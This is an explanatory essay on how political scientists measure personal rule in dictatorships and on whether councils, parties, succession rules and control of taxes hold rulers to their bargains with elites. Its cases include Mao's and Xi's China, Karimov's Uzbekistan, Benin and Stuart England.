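Adding up the yeses would treat all eight signs as equally informative. Geddes and colleagues instead use an item response model, a method common in exam scoring, where a right answer to a hard question reveals more than a right answer to an easy one. If *θ* is the leader's unobserved power, the chance that he shows sign *j* is

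*1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))*.

The difficulty, *bⱼ*, is the level of power at which a leader has a 50% chance of showing the sign. The discrimination, *aⱼ*, measures how sharply the sign separates stronger leaders from weaker ones.

Suppose *a* = 2 for both loyal promotions and a private army, but *b* is 0 for promotions and 1.5 for the army. A leader with *θ* = 0 has a 50 percent chance of controlling promotions and a 5 percent chance of having a private army. At *θ* = 1.5, the chances are 95 and 50 percent, so the private army is the better sign of great power. If *a* were 0.5 for promotions, the chance of controlling them would rise only from 50 to 68 percent over the same range, so they would be a weak sign of power. The model estimates all these quantities together, and each leader's result is converted to a score between 0 and 1.

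China's score starts low after 1949, when the Communist leadership was highly collegial. It rises modestly in the 1950s as Mao Zedong gained power, drops after the failure of his Great Leap Forward, and climbs rapidly in the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s. It falls again in the 1970s as Mao's health failed. The leadership then became unusually collegial, except for a short time when Deng Xiaoping dominated it. The series ends before Xi Jinping took office.

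Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, use the eight indicators separately to see which steps leaders take. On average, scores rise quickly in a leader's first years and level off after about twenty years. Most leaders begin by appointing loyalists, usually within a year of taking office. Of 466 dictators, 93 never took any of the eight steps.

Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union for 18 years, is one of the 93, although he pushed Shelepin and Podgorny out of the leadership. The purge indicator covers only officers the leader jails or kills, so a leader can retire his civilian rivals without raising his score.

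The model also assumes that each sign means the same thing everywhere, which is doubtful for founding a party. Leaders whose first step in civilian politics was to found a party averaged 0.31 on the index over their time in office, compared with 0.51 for those who began by appointing loyalists. Most of these party founders led military regimes, and a general may found a party because he can't rely on the army.

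### Where the measures disagree

Gandhi and Sumner (2020), in *Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies*, also use an item response model but put more weight on political office and less on control of armed force. Their indicators include the number of posts the ruler holds and whether his close relatives hold office.

Gandhi and Sumner's measure and the Geddes index agree only weakly. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared these and four other measures, after turning each into a simple division between personalist and other dictatorships. The correlation between the two was only 0.125, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Most of the other pairs had correlations of around 0.2. Correlations among common measures of whether a country is a dictatorship at all were much higher, ranging from 0.73 to 0.92.

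Cutting each scale in two throws away information, which probably explains some of the disagreement. But the six measures also conflict over important cases, such as Mao's China and Iran under both the shah and the ayatollahs. The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusions. Blattman and colleagues find slower economic growth in personalist dictatorships than in other dictatorships when they use Gandhi and Sumner's measure, but no clear difference when they use the Geddes index.

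Measures of personal rule can agree and still be wrong. They broadly agree that Augusto Pinochet's Chile was personalist, yet the secret transcripts Barros studied show the other commanders blocking Pinochet's attempts to take over lawmaking. The rubber-stamp indicator may be part of the problem, because Escribà-Folch and Timoneda say it also covers regimes with no party committee. A junta that can veto the leader's decisions but has no ruling party could then look like one that approves whatever the leader wants.

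Formal posts can mislead in Russia too. Dmitry Medvedev was president from 2008 to 2012 while Vladimir Putin served as prime minister, and outsiders argued about who was in charge. To find out, Baturo and Mikhaylov (2014), in *Reading The Tea Leaves*, studied the speeches of regional governors, whose careers depended on judging this correctly. In 2009, the governors' speeches still favored neither man.

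Baturo and Elkink (2016), in *Dynamics of regime personalisation and patron-client networks in Russia, 1999–2014*, traced the ties between patrons and their clients in the elite and asked experts how much influence key figures had over policy. They expanded this work into a book, *The new Kremlinology* (2021). This approach can detect a powerful man with a minor title, or a minister who owes his whole career to the president. But it takes detailed knowledge of one country, so it is hard to compare Putin's power with Xi's this way. The experts may also be repeating a leader's reputation.

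### How many dictatorships are personalist?

*The global rise of personalized politics* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2017) reports that personalist regimes rose from 23 percent of dictatorships in 1988 to about 40 percent by the mid-2010s. It argues that politics was becoming more personal even outside dictatorships.

The personalist share of dictatorships can rise without more leaders escaping their allies' control, because it also rises when other dictatorships become democracies. Suppose that 23 of 100 dictatorships are personalist. If 40 of the others become democracies, the personalist share rises to 38 percent. Many military and one-party regimes fell around the end of the Cold War, which probably explains part of the increase.

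The end of the Cold War is unlikely to explain all of the rise in personal rule, because the rise began long before then. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda report that the average score on the Geddes index rose gradually and more or less steadily from 1950 to 2010, with averages mostly between about 0.35 and 0.45.

Counts like the one from 2017 also require researchers to sort regimes into types. In 1999 Geddes introduced an influential classification of regimes as personalist, military or single-party, and later added monarchies. Each regime kept one label for as long as it lasted. Svolik objected that such types "are neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive". A general who takes power in a coup, founds a party and fills it with his relatives fits three of them. It is also hard to say when his regime changes from military to personalist, because "military" describes who rules and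 "personalist" describes how much power one man has.

Scoring every regime each year answers much of this objection. In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright treats party dominance, military rule and personalism as separate dimensions, so a regime can score high on more than one. Wright also finds that these dimensions are distinct from a country's level of democracy. The Soviet Union after Stalin was a harsh dictatorship with a fairly collective leadership, while Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has kept competitive elections but concentrated power in one man.

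Counting personalist regimes from a yearly score requires a cutoff. Blattman and colleagues use the median of the Geddes index, which automatically classifies about half of all dictatorships as personalist. The January 2026 revision of their paper puts the current number of personalist regimes only at "a few dozen", depending on the measure.

Dictatorships rule about 40 percent of the world's countries, according to *How Dictatorships Work* by Geddes, Wright and Frantz. If about 40 percent of those dictatorships are personalist, a rough calculation gives around 30 such regimes, or one country in six. Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* includes Russia, Belarus, China, North Korea, Eritrea and Nicaragua among its examples.

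Confident claims that personal rule is increasing rest on little evidence from the last fifteen years. Blattman and colleagues compare versions of the two main indices that end in 2008 and 2010. Putin and Xi have clearly gained power since then, but two prominent cases don't show what has happened in the average dictatorship.

### Whether the founders were united

The indices also help explain why some leaders gain so much more power than others. Geddes and colleagues trace much of the difference to whether the group that first seized power was already united and disciplined. If it was, its members can bargain with the new leader much as a labor union bargains with an employer. If it was divided, he can deal with each faction separately and let them compete for his favor.

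Islam Karimov's rise in Uzbekistan is their main example. When he became the republic's Communist Party leader in 1989, he had no power base of his own. The regional networks known as clans backed him because they distrusted each other, and their leaders saw him as a puppet. In 1991 he banned the Communist Party, and many members of the legislature lost their privileges as a result. He then abolished the vice presidency, held by his strongest rival, and arrested some of the rival's allies. The other clans didn't defend them.

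Most clans kept supporting Karimov even as he reduced their influence, because they still did better inside the regime than outside it. Some controlled banks, oil or the cotton trade. By the 2000s, few people outside his own family still benefited.

Geddes and colleagues measure how divided each group was before it took power, so a leader's later efforts to divide his allies can't affect the measure. They report that the data support their argument, but the correlation alone can't prove that division led to personal rule. Something else, such as a weak state or deep ethnic rivalries, may have both divided the group and later helped its leader.

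Discipline in the army matters because officers with troops, who should be able to demand a large share of power, also have to keep their side of the bargain. In *Dictatorial Survival Strategies in Challenging Conditions*, a later chapter of their book, Geddes and colleagues describe how such bargains failed in Benin. The army had only 1,700 men in 1965 and was split by region, ethnicity and generation. Military rulers tried sharing power with representatives of many factions, even bringing captains, lieutenants and sergeants into the leadership, but other officers still overthrew them.

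The officers in the government could threaten the leader, but they couldn't promise him safety, because their own subordinates might not obey them. A leader in this position gains little by sharing power. Mathieu Kérékou, who took over in Benin's 1972 coup, at first consulted the main factions, as his predecessors had, and survived several coup attempts. In 1974 he began building a civilian party, with six close friends in its politburo. Its support helped him remove his most dangerous rivals from posts where they commanded troops, and he kept power until 1990.

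In a professional army, commanders can promise their subordinates' obedience as well as threaten a coup, so the leader has more reason to share power with them. Undisciplined armies can therefore produce both frequent coups and personal rule. Geddes's earlier paper *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) finds that dictators from less professional armies are more likely to found parties, as Kérékou did.

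### Reading power from success

The first years of a regime seem to have lasting effects. Among the first leaders of new dictatorships, those who scored in the top third of the index during their first three years stayed in office for an average of 14.7 years, compared with 7.8 years for those in the bottom third. Geddes and colleagues explain this much as Svolik does, arguing that a leader's early gains in power make later ones easier. They add that allies used to being consulted find it easier to resist together when the leader stops consulting them.

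This comparison is better than that in some earlier studies, which treated long-serving leaders as powerful and so made it true by definition that powerful leaders last longer. But using early scores doesn't remove the problem completely. A leader whose colleagues overthrow him after six months has had little time to appoint relatives or build a private army, so his low score may partly reflect his short time in office. Researchers also rely on histories written later, and a historian who knows that a leader became a tyrant may see his first appointments as more sinister than they looked at the time.

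The same difficulty affects research on the order in which leaders take steps to control the armed forces. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda find that seven leaders who began with a purge alone lasted only 3.7 years on average. Eight others, who first promoted loyal officers and took control of the security services, then purged officers later, lasted 22.6 years on average. But their purges came after more than eight years on average, and a leader had to survive until the purge to be counted in this group. The figures fit the idea that purges are safer once a leader has prepared for them, but they exaggerate how much the order matters.

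### Loyal or afraid?

A committee that never disagrees with the leader may be too frightened to speak. Its members may also agree with him, or may have settled their differences in private before the meeting. Or he may be avoiding proposals he expects them to reject. In that case they have real power, but a researcher who looks for open disagreement will miss it.

Public praise is just as hard to interpret. *Personalization and Elite Rhetoric* (Baturo 2025) studies what leads officials to mention the autocrat more often in their speeches. They may do so because they fear repression, but they may also want to associate themselves with a popular leader.

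Sometimes only a confrontation reveals how much power an ally has. In 1998 Karimov dismissed Ismoil Jurabekov, the head of Uzbekistan's most powerful clan, along with many of his associates. Karimov had removed other senior figures without trouble, so he had good reason to think he could do it again. A few months later, he narrowly escaped an assassination attempt that, according to Geddes and colleagues, was attributed to Jurabekov, and he reinstated him. Karimov dismissed Jurabekov again in 2004, and Jurabekov did not return.

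## Can parties, councils and term limits hold a leader to the bargain?

Uzbekistan's 1992 constitution limited the president to two five-year terms. Karimov used referendums in 1995 and 2002 to extend his time in office, won further elections in 2007 and 2015, and was still president when he died in 2016.

Most dictatorships have institutions that look as if they should restrain the leader. Meng (2020) reports in *Constraining Dictatorship* that between 1946 and 2008 authoritarian leaders had a ruling party 87 percent of the time and a legislature 85 percent of the time. About 93 percent of autocracies had a constitution. Because these institutions are so common, their existence alone can't explain why some leaders keep their bargains and others don't. A useful theory has to explain how an institution makes it harder for a leader to break the bargain.

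### What allies can learn from a council

An institution may hold a leader to the bargain by letting his allies find out when he has cheated one of them. Meng and colleagues describe a 2008 model by Roger Myerson in which a ruler needs agents to do difficult work, such as fighting off invaders. He would rather not pay them once they have won, and because they expect this, they don't fight. He can solve the problem by letting them meet in a court or parliament, where each learns how he has treated the others.

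In a hypothetical example, a ruler's office is worth 100 to him, and he owes each of ten captains 5. If he secretly cheats one captain, that captain stops defending him, and his chance of surviving the next attack falls from 90 to 87 percent. He cheats because he saves 5 for an expected loss of only 3. If the captains meet regularly and would all desert him over the mistreatment of one, cheating would cut his chance of survival to 30 percent. His expected loss would then be 60, so he pays the captain what he owes.

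The meeting gives the captains information, but the ruler fears them because they have soldiers. The captains must also be willing to act on what they learn. A captain who expects to receive his colleague's share may hear of the cheating and do nothing.

In Boix and Svolik's model, allies who can't tell a crisis from theft by the leader sometimes rebel against a leader who has done nothing wrong. A council or legislature prevents this mistake by letting them check the accounts.

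In the earlier example, the leader promised his allies 60 percent of the benefits (*β* = 0.6), and good times came in four periods out of five (*p* = 0.8). With a council, he is safe in a crisis, so the value of keeping his promise becomes

*V = p(1 − β) / (1 − δ)*.

The condition for paying is still *φ(1 + δV) ≥ β*, where *φ* is his chance of overthrow if he cheats. If *β* is larger than *φ*, he now pays whenever

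*δ ≥ (β − φ) / ((β − φ) + φp(1 − β))*.

| Leader's share of power, *λ* | Least patience at which he pays, without a council | With a council | Risk of overthrow per period for an honest leader without a council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8% |
| 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 6.5% |

A leader with a discount factor of 0.63 keeps the bargain with or without a council if he holds 0.3 of the power. If he holds 0.5, he keeps it only with a council. If he holds 0.65, he breaks it even with one, because his allies can find out that he has cheated them but lack the power to deter him.

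The council only slightly affects whether the leader keeps his promise, but it does much more for his safety. In the model, an honest leader with half the power has only a 43 percent chance of lasting ten periods without a council, and faces no risk of rebellion with one. For a patient leader (*δ* = 0.9), the council raises the value of office from 1.9 to 3.2, which gives him his own reason to let allies see the books.

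Councils matter more where crises are frequent. If only half of all periods are good, a leader with half the power needs patience of 0.83 without a council but 0.71 with one. All these figures assume that the council's information is accurate, and a leader who appoints the accountants may leave his allies as uncertain as before.

### Careers inside a party

Magaloni doubts that legislative seats are worth much by themselves, because a dictator can ignore a member's requests or take the seat away. A party can do more if it controls who gets government posts. An ally who stays loyal then has some chance of a post in each future period, and can expect better ones as he rises.

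This gives loyalty a value it lacked in the simple game from her article. In that game's numerical version, the top office was worth 100 and an ally could expect 15 from conspiring and rebelling. With a discount factor of 0.9, that office pays 10 a year. Suppose a loyal ally has an 80 percent chance each year of holding a lesser post, which pays 2 next year and 3 percent more each year after. This career is worth about 20 to him today, so he prefers it to conspiracy.

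If an ally thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that the leader will destroy the party's control over posts, the career is worth only about 8, and he conspires. So Magaloni's solution depends on allies expecting the party to last. Meng finds in *Accessing the State* that almost half of the ruling parties in dominant-party regimes between 1946 and 2008 did not survive their founding leader's death or departure.

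### The Catch-22 of weak institutions

A leader who most needs an institution to make his promises believable may be unable to create a credible one. Meng and colleagues call this a Catch-22. If he can easily close the parliament, fire the party's leaders or pack the court, his promise to respect these institutions is hardly more believable than a promise to pay elites.

In a model by Robert Powell, a power-sharing deal would give a challenger a permanent part of the budget. The deal takes time to complete, and the ruler can't commit to leaving it alone in the meantime. If the challenger expects a payoff of 32 from fighting now and 40 from a completed deal, he should accept only if the chance that the ruler will wreck it is 20 percent or less. If the chance is higher, he does better to fight, even though both would be better off if the deal held.

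After the fall of Omar al-Bashir in 2019, Sudan's generals agreed to a transition that would lead to elections in 39 months. Instead, they seized full control in October 2021.

Strong institutions can also discourage leaders from sharing power. A small concession may help allies win larger ones later, until the leader has given away more than he intended. If he foresees this, he may decide against making the first concession.

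Some parties escape the Catch-22 because the leader did not create them. Meng and colleagues note that parties founded before a regime takes power usually have their own base of support, whereas those founded by a sitting president are typically his personal instruments. This advantage is hard to copy because it depends on the party's history before the regime took power.

### Giving a rival the means to replace the leader

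After independence, Tanzania and Guinea each had a founding president, a single ruling party, a legislature that met regularly and elections held on schedule. Julius Nyerere retired as Tanzania's president in 1985, and his chosen successor took over smoothly. When Guinea's president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, died in 1984, soldiers seized power before the regime had settled on a successor, then dissolved the party and the assembly.

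Meng traces the difference to who held the posts just below the president. Tanzania's constitution came to include term limits and named the vice president as successor, and its presidents regularly filled the vice presidency and the defense ministry. Guinea's constitution had no clear succession procedure. Sékou Touré had no prime minister or defense minister for more than half his time in office, and his defense ministers lasted less than three years on average.

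In Meng's theory, such appointments constrain a leader because they change who has power. A vice president can use the office to build a following. The other elites also know whom to support as a replacement if the leader breaks his promises. This addresses the problem in selectorate theory that allies may tolerate a bad leader because they have no successor they trust.

A leader would accept this danger if he were weak enough. In Meng's two-period model, he and the elites divide benefits worth 1 in each period, and fighting destroys some of the benefits that remain. Suppose it destroys 10 percent, and the elites have an 85 percent chance of winning now but expect their chance to average only 45 percent in the next period. Fighting now is worth 1.53 to them. If they wait, they can expect a share worth about 0.41 next period, so the leader would have to give them about 1.12 now, which is more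 than the 1 available.

The dictator can solve the problem by appointing a vice president who will make the elites stronger later. If this raises their average future chance of winning to 59 percent, they can expect about 0.53 in the next period, and giving them everything he has now is enough to keep the peace. He ends up with about 0.47 in total, compared with 0.27 from fighting. If the elites' present chance of winning were only 50 percent, he could keep their support by giving them about half of the current benefits and would not need to create a rival.

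This implies that a leader may accept lasting constraints because he was unlucky at the start. Even if he expects to be strong later, he has to survive the first period. The model also assumes that he can't dismiss the vice president as soon as the danger passes. If he could, the elites would disregard the appointment, and the Catch-22 would return.

### Evidence from African successions

Meng tested the argument on 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, from independence or majority rule to 2010. According to Wescott's review of the book (2021), leaders usually adopted succession rules within their first year and rarely revoked them. Regimes that combined these rules with stable appointments to senior posts lasted longer, faced fewer coup attempts and were much more likely to have peaceful successions.

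The result gives the theory some support, because Meng finds that weaker leaders are the ones who accept constraints, and weak leaders should ordinarily fall sooner. But elites who can agree on a successor may already trust each other more than those who can't, and that trust could explain both the succession rule and the peace. Stable appointments are also easier to maintain where nobody is attempting coups.

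Term limits mattered much less in Meng's results, because they set when the leader must leave but not who replaces him. In a related talk, summarized by the New Economic School, Meng examined successions around the world from 1946 to 2015 and found that having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful succession. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng 2021) argues that a good succession rule has to let the old leader leave safely and make the new one strong enough to take over.

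Scholars disagree somewhat about how succession rules prevent coups. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, argue that the rules give ambitious elites a reason to wait their turn, which makes it harder for plotters to find partners. Meng argues that they help elites coordinate against a leader who cheats. If Frantz and Stein are right, a succession rule may keep a leader safe without making him more honest, since an heir who is waiting his turn has less reason to punish him for mistreating someone else.

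An heir can also become impatient. Meng and colleagues describe a "crown prince effect", in which a successor uses his position to overthrow the leader, perhaps because he fears losing his place. Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, largely avoided this danger by giving each president a single six-year term and the right to choose his successor, so the heir never had long to wait. But this arrangement limited a president's time in office more than his power while he was there.

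### Do legislatures make dictators safer?

Boix and Svolik also tested their theory on data and found that leaders who ruled with institutions such as parties and legislatures tended to stay in office longer. Tung and Wu (2021), in *What Can Comparative Authoritarianism Tell Us About China Under Xi Jinping*, list this study among several that link such institutions to longer-lived regimes, faster growth or more investment.

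Such a correlation has several possible explanations. A leader who survives for many years has more time to set up a legislature. Leaders also choose their institutions, and Gehlbach and colleagues stress that a theory has to explain both why anyone obeys the rules and what happens when they do. About two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions.

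Many studies recorded only whether a legislature existed, so they counted Sékou Touré's assembly, which did little except approve his proposals, the same as one that could reject a budget. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (Hecht 2025) used a statistical model to estimate how much real influence each legislature had over policy and state resources. Its dataset covers 6,814 country-years from 1946 to 2023, including hybrid regimes as well as full dictatorships.

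Hecht repeated earlier studies with the new measure and did not find the same results. If anything, leaders who shared more power with legislatures were more likely to lose office through coups and revolts. Hecht suggests that researchers have paid too little attention to how institutions strengthen a leader's opponents.

This finding seriously challenges the claim that legislatures stabilize dictatorships, but it doesn't show that legislatures cause coups. By Meng's logic, weak leaders share power because they are already in danger, so they might have fallen even sooner without a legislature. The finding is also less damaging to the idea that legislatures restrain leaders. An institution that makes the threat of removal more credible could get most leaders to keep the bargain and still lead to more removals.

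Hecht's results concern legislatures, while Meng's strongest results concern succession rules and senior appointments. Both fit the view that an institution matters when it gives particular people power. Hecht and Meng disagree about whether giving people this power usually makes the leader safer.

### China after Mao

China is a useful test because many scholars thought its institutions worked. Party rules had done little to restrain Mao Zedong. The Chinese Communist Party's 1956 rules gave each party congress a five-year term, but the next congress did not meet until 1969. Mao dismissed his defense minister, Peng Dehuai, in 1959 for criticizing the Great Leap Forward. In a well-known account, Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, held up a copy of the constitution when Red Guards came to denounce him in 1967, during the Cultural Revolution. Liu died in custody in 1969.

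After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues tried to prevent another dictatorship like his. *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018) describes how they introduced fixed terms and mandatory retirement, delegated authority to government agencies, and held regular meetings of party bodies. The core of the system was the Politburo Standing Committee, a group of five to nine people at the top of the party. *Chinese Politics in the Xi Jinping Era* (Brookings, 2016), by the political scientist Cheng Li, reports that observers saw the next two leaders, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, as merely "first among equals" on the committee.

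The top leader normally held three posts: party general secretary, state president and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Tung and Wu point out that only the presidency, the least powerful of the three, had a formal two-term limit. Custom alone limited the other two. It also required Standing Committee members to retire if they were 68 or older when a new committee took office.

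Hu became party leader in November 2002 and president in March 2003. Gang Lin calls this the first smooth transfer of power in the People's Republic not prompted by a death or political crisis. But Jiang kept the military chairmanship until 2004 and remained influential for most of Hu's time in office. In *Hu Jintao and the Limits of Institutionalization*, Fewsmith (2021) argues that Jiang manipulated the "rules of the game" so that Hu could not consolidate power.

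Much of the restraint on Hu therefore came from Jiang Zemin, his retired predecessor, and the people Jiang had promoted, even though it looked institutional. Tung and Wu draw the general lesson that orderly succession can increase tension at the top, because a new leader who did not inherit his post from a friend or father may have to share power with a predecessor he doesn't trust.

### Xi Jinping and the end of the two-term custom

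*Balances, Norms and Institutions* quotes Svolik, who wrote while Xi Jinping was still heir apparent that people would expect Xi to leave after ten years at most and to answer to party institutions. Svolik left open whether Xi would comply, but his own theory gave reason for doubt. He argued that such institutions last only while allies can credibly threaten the leader.

Others were more confident. According to ChinaFile's *China: The Struggle at the Top*, Li predicted that the retirement age would force Xi to give a rival faction a majority of the next Politburo. But Xi's allies did well at the 2017 party congress, and the rival faction lost ground. By 2022, it had almost disappeared from the top leadership.

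| Rule or custom | Under Jiang and Hu | Under Xi |
|---|---|---|
| Two terms as president (constitution) | Both left after two | The legislature abolished the limit in 2018, and Xi began a third term in 2023 |
| Limited time as party leader (custom) | Jiang served 13 years and Hu served 10 | Xi began a third five-year term in October 2022 |
| Retirement from the Standing Committee at 68 (custom) | Jiang stayed at 71 in 1997, but later colleagues retired | Xi stayed at 69 in 2022, while two colleagues left at 67 |
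| A successor visible in advance (custom) | Hu joined the Standing Committee in 1992 and Xi in 2007 | No heir has emerged |
| No prosecution of retired Standing Committee members (custom since the early 1980s) | Respected | A court sentenced Zhou Yongkang to life in prison in 2015 |

The 2018 amendment removing China's presidential term limit passed by 2,958 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. Legally, Xi could have remained party leader and military chairman without it. The amendment mattered more because it showed every member of the elite at once that he did not plan to leave on time and that nobody would openly oppose him. A term limit gives a leader's allies a clear violation to organize against, but Xi's allies did not act on this one.

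### Did the rules fail, or did elites want a stronger leader?

*Balances, Norms and Institutions* argues that elite politics in the party never became institutionalized. The evidence goes back well before Xi. In the 1980s, Deng was neither general secretary nor president, but he and other party elders forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. Leaders also applied their own rules mainly to other people. In 1997, Jiang's rival Qiao Shi retired at 72 under a new age limit of 70, while Jiang, at 71, kept his posts.

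On this view, the balance of power among living politicians limited Jiang and Hu. Jiang had to respect Deng and the other elders, and Hu had to deal with Jiang. Xi had two living predecessors, but Jiang was 86 when Xi took office, and Hu gave up the military chairmanship at once instead of keeping it for two years, as Jiang had.

The other explanation is that elites wanted someone stronger. Under Hu, the nine members of the Standing Committee each controlled their own area of policy, and Zhou Yongkang had built a powerful base in the police and courts. Corruption was spreading, and in early 2012 a scandal brought down Bo Xilai, an ambitious regional party chief. When Xi took over that November, the leadership reduced the Standing Committee to seven members and removed the security chief's seat. Xi also received the party and military posts together. These changes came before he had purged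 anyone important, so fear of him can't explain them.

This explanation accounts well for Xi's strong start but less well for what came later. Leaders who wanted a stronger leader to fight corruption did not necessarily want him to rule indefinitely, and some lost their own clients in the anti-corruption campaign that followed. The near-unanimous vote in 2018 is weak evidence of what elites wanted, because opposing Xi had become dangerous by then.

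Weak rules and elite choice are compatible explanations. In the worked example, a council helps a leader with half the power and a discount factor of 0.63 keep his bargain, but it can't once he has 65% of the power. China's elites may have wanted something like the first situation but had no reliable way to stop Xi from reaching the second. Elite choice seems to better explain why the change began so quickly, and weak rules why it was hard to reverse.

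China also shows a limit of measures like Meng's for Africa, which judge institutions by their formal features. China has a vice president who would succeed to a vacant presidency, and it usually has a separate defense minister, but the presidency is largely ceremonial and the defense minister doesn't command the armed forces. The constitution gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission overall responsibility for the commission's work. The other members of the Standing Committee could outvote Xi, but they had no troops to defend a decision he refused to accept. Hu and Xi each sat on the commission as a civilian vice chairman before taking power, but Xi has never appointed one.

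### The purge of the high command

Xi's senior officers were therefore the people best placed to threaten him. In 2022, he chose six of them to serve under him on the Central Military Commission. He removed one, Defense Minister Li Shangfu, in 2023. Miao Hua, who oversaw political loyalty and promotions, was suspended in November 2024. In October 2025, the party expelled Miao and He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice chairmen. In January 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of the other vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. This left the commission with Xi and one officer, Zhang Shengmin, who had run the military's anti-corruption body.

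The official charges against these men were mainly for corruption and other violations of discipline, and the charges may well be true. The armed forces' newspaper also accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of undermining the system that gives the chairman final responsibility. Outsiders can't tell whether the two men had resisted Xi or he only feared that they might.

The Lowy Institute's *After Xi* asked whether Xi resembled Stalin after the purges of the 1930s, with his rivals gone and no successor in place, or whether his power would provoke a reaction that forced him out. Xi's third term and the military purges strengthen the comparison with Stalin. A leader who still had to bargain with his generals could hardly have removed five out of six without visible resistance. But the purges also show that Xi did not trust the officers he had picked himself. Zhang Youxia's family had long-standing ties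 to Xi's, and Xi had kept Zhang on in 2022 at 72, well past the usual retirement age.

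## What happened to parliaments when kings had their own money?

The colleagues who could have outvoted Xi Jinping had no troops to defend their decision. Early modern parliaments usually had none either, but some controlled taxes that the king needed. Their members could punish him without rebelling, by refusing to pay. That threat was strong only if he couldn't raise enough money without them.

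### The fiscal bargain

In a fiscal bargain, taxpayers give a ruler revenue in exchange for influence over policy. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, explain why a ruler who only wants money might agree to this. When he raises a tax, people may hide their wealth, move it abroad or produce less. He may collect more if they are willing to pay, so he adopts policies they like, such as using the navy to protect their trade. People whose wealth is easy to move can get the best terms.

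In an invented example, landowners and merchants each have taxable wealth of 100. A tax at rate *t* drives away a fraction *et* of this wealth, where *e* measures how easily it escapes. If the king adopts a policy that the taxpayers value as much as a tax cut of *g*, the fraction falls to *e(t − g)*, and his revenue is

*R = 100t(1 − e(t − g))*.

Suppose the policy is worth a tax cut of 10 percentage points (*g* = 0.1). The table shows the tax rates that would bring the king the most revenue.

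| Taxpayers | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Landowners (*e* = 1) | 50% tax, revenue of 25 | 55% tax, revenue of 30.25 |
| Merchants (*e* = 4) | 12.5% tax, revenue of 6.25 | 17.5% tax, revenue of 12.25 |

A king who needs 10 a year can get it from the landowners without consulting them. To get it from the merchants, he has to give them the policy they want. The merchants gain from this exchange because they pay 5 more in tax and get a policy worth 10 to them. But if the king already has an income of 5 from his own estates, he can raise the other 5 from the merchants without giving them the policy.

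The king may still take the money and then change the policy. Each merchant can respond by moving his wealth the next year, without waiting for the others. This avoids much of the free riding that makes rebellion difficult. But the threat is weak in wartime, when a king who fears losing his throne may care little about next year's revenue.

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), Levi argues that rulers try to collect as much as they can, given their bargaining power, the costs of negotiating and enforcing taxes, and how much they value the future. Levi argues that medieval English kings had less bargaining power than French kings and so made concessions that French kings avoided. The Parliament that resulted later helped English kings collect more tax, which Levi calls a paradox.

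### Charles I and the cost of war

In the early seventeenth century, people expected an English king to pay for ordinary government from his own income and to ask Parliament for taxes mainly in wartime. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) reports that in 1617 James I received about £190,000 from customs duties, £80,000 from crown lands and £180,000 from other sources, such as managing the estates of underage heirs. He spent £486,000, leaving a deficit of £36,000. English monarchs covered such gaps partly by selling land, which reduced their future income.

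The Stuart kings also demanded loans. In 1617, James borrowed nearly £100,000 for one year at 10 percent interest, but the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. His son Charles I collected customs duties without Parliament's consent. After quarrels over taxes and religion, he dissolved Parliament in 1629 and did not call another for eleven years.

Charles made peace with France and Spain, which greatly cut his expenses. He then revived old royal rights. He fined landowners who had not taken up knighthoods, which brought in roughly £170,000 in total. He also expanded ship money, a charge that kings had traditionally imposed on coastal areas in emergencies. Charles demanded it from the coast in 1634 and from the whole country in 1635, although England was at peace. At its height, it raised about £150,000 to £200,000 a year.

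North and Weingast put government spending in the mid-1630s at about £1 million a year. They find that higher customs duties brought the crown close to solvency and to being able to survive without Parliament.

Charles could not pay for a major war this way. In 1637 he imposed a new prayer book on Scotland, where he was also king, and the Scots rebelled. His first campaign against them, in 1639, achieved little. A second would cost an estimated £1 million, or at least five years of ship money at its best. By then, ship money was also failing. Charles could raise it without a vote in Parliament, but he still needed the cooperation of local elites because he relied on county sheriffs and local constables to collect it from their neighbors. His 1639 demand brought in only about a fifth of what he asked for.

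Charles recalled Parliament in April 1640 and offered to give up ship money in exchange for a large tax grant. Members wanted him to address their complaints first, and he dissolved Parliament after three weeks. Later that year, he seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London. The Scots then invaded northern England and made him agree to pay their army £850 a day, or more than £300,000 a year. In November, he had to call another Parliament.

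In 1641, the new Parliament made ship money illegal, required regular parliaments and abolished the Star Chamber, a royal court that could overrule other courts in the king's favor. Charles also had to agree not to dissolve this Parliament without its consent. Civil war began in 1642. North and Weingast think his opponents would probably have failed if he had kept a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did.

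### James II and the limits of money

When Charles's younger son became king as James II in 1685, a friendly Parliament gave him the kind of income his father had lacked. It granted him the main customs and excise duties for life and added new duties on goods such as wine, sugar and tobacco. Trade was growing, and his income approached £2 million a year. He suspended Parliament that November, after members objected to his appointment of Catholic officers, and it did not meet again during his reign.

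Parliament had given the king the means to rule without it. If it had granted the duties for only a few years, he would have had to ask it for more. But the crown had influenced who sat in this Parliament by rewriting the charters of many towns. Of 104 members from these towns, only one belonged to the Whigs, the party most opposed to James.

James used his income to build an army of more than 30,000 men, but he alienated the Tories, who had been his main supporters. In 1688, prominent politicians from both parties invited his Dutch son-in-law, William of Orange, to intervene. When William landed with an army, several of James's senior officers, including John Churchill, defected to William, and James fled to France. James's income had freed him from Parliament but had not made his officers loyal. His overthrow was close to an allies' rebellion, with foreign help.

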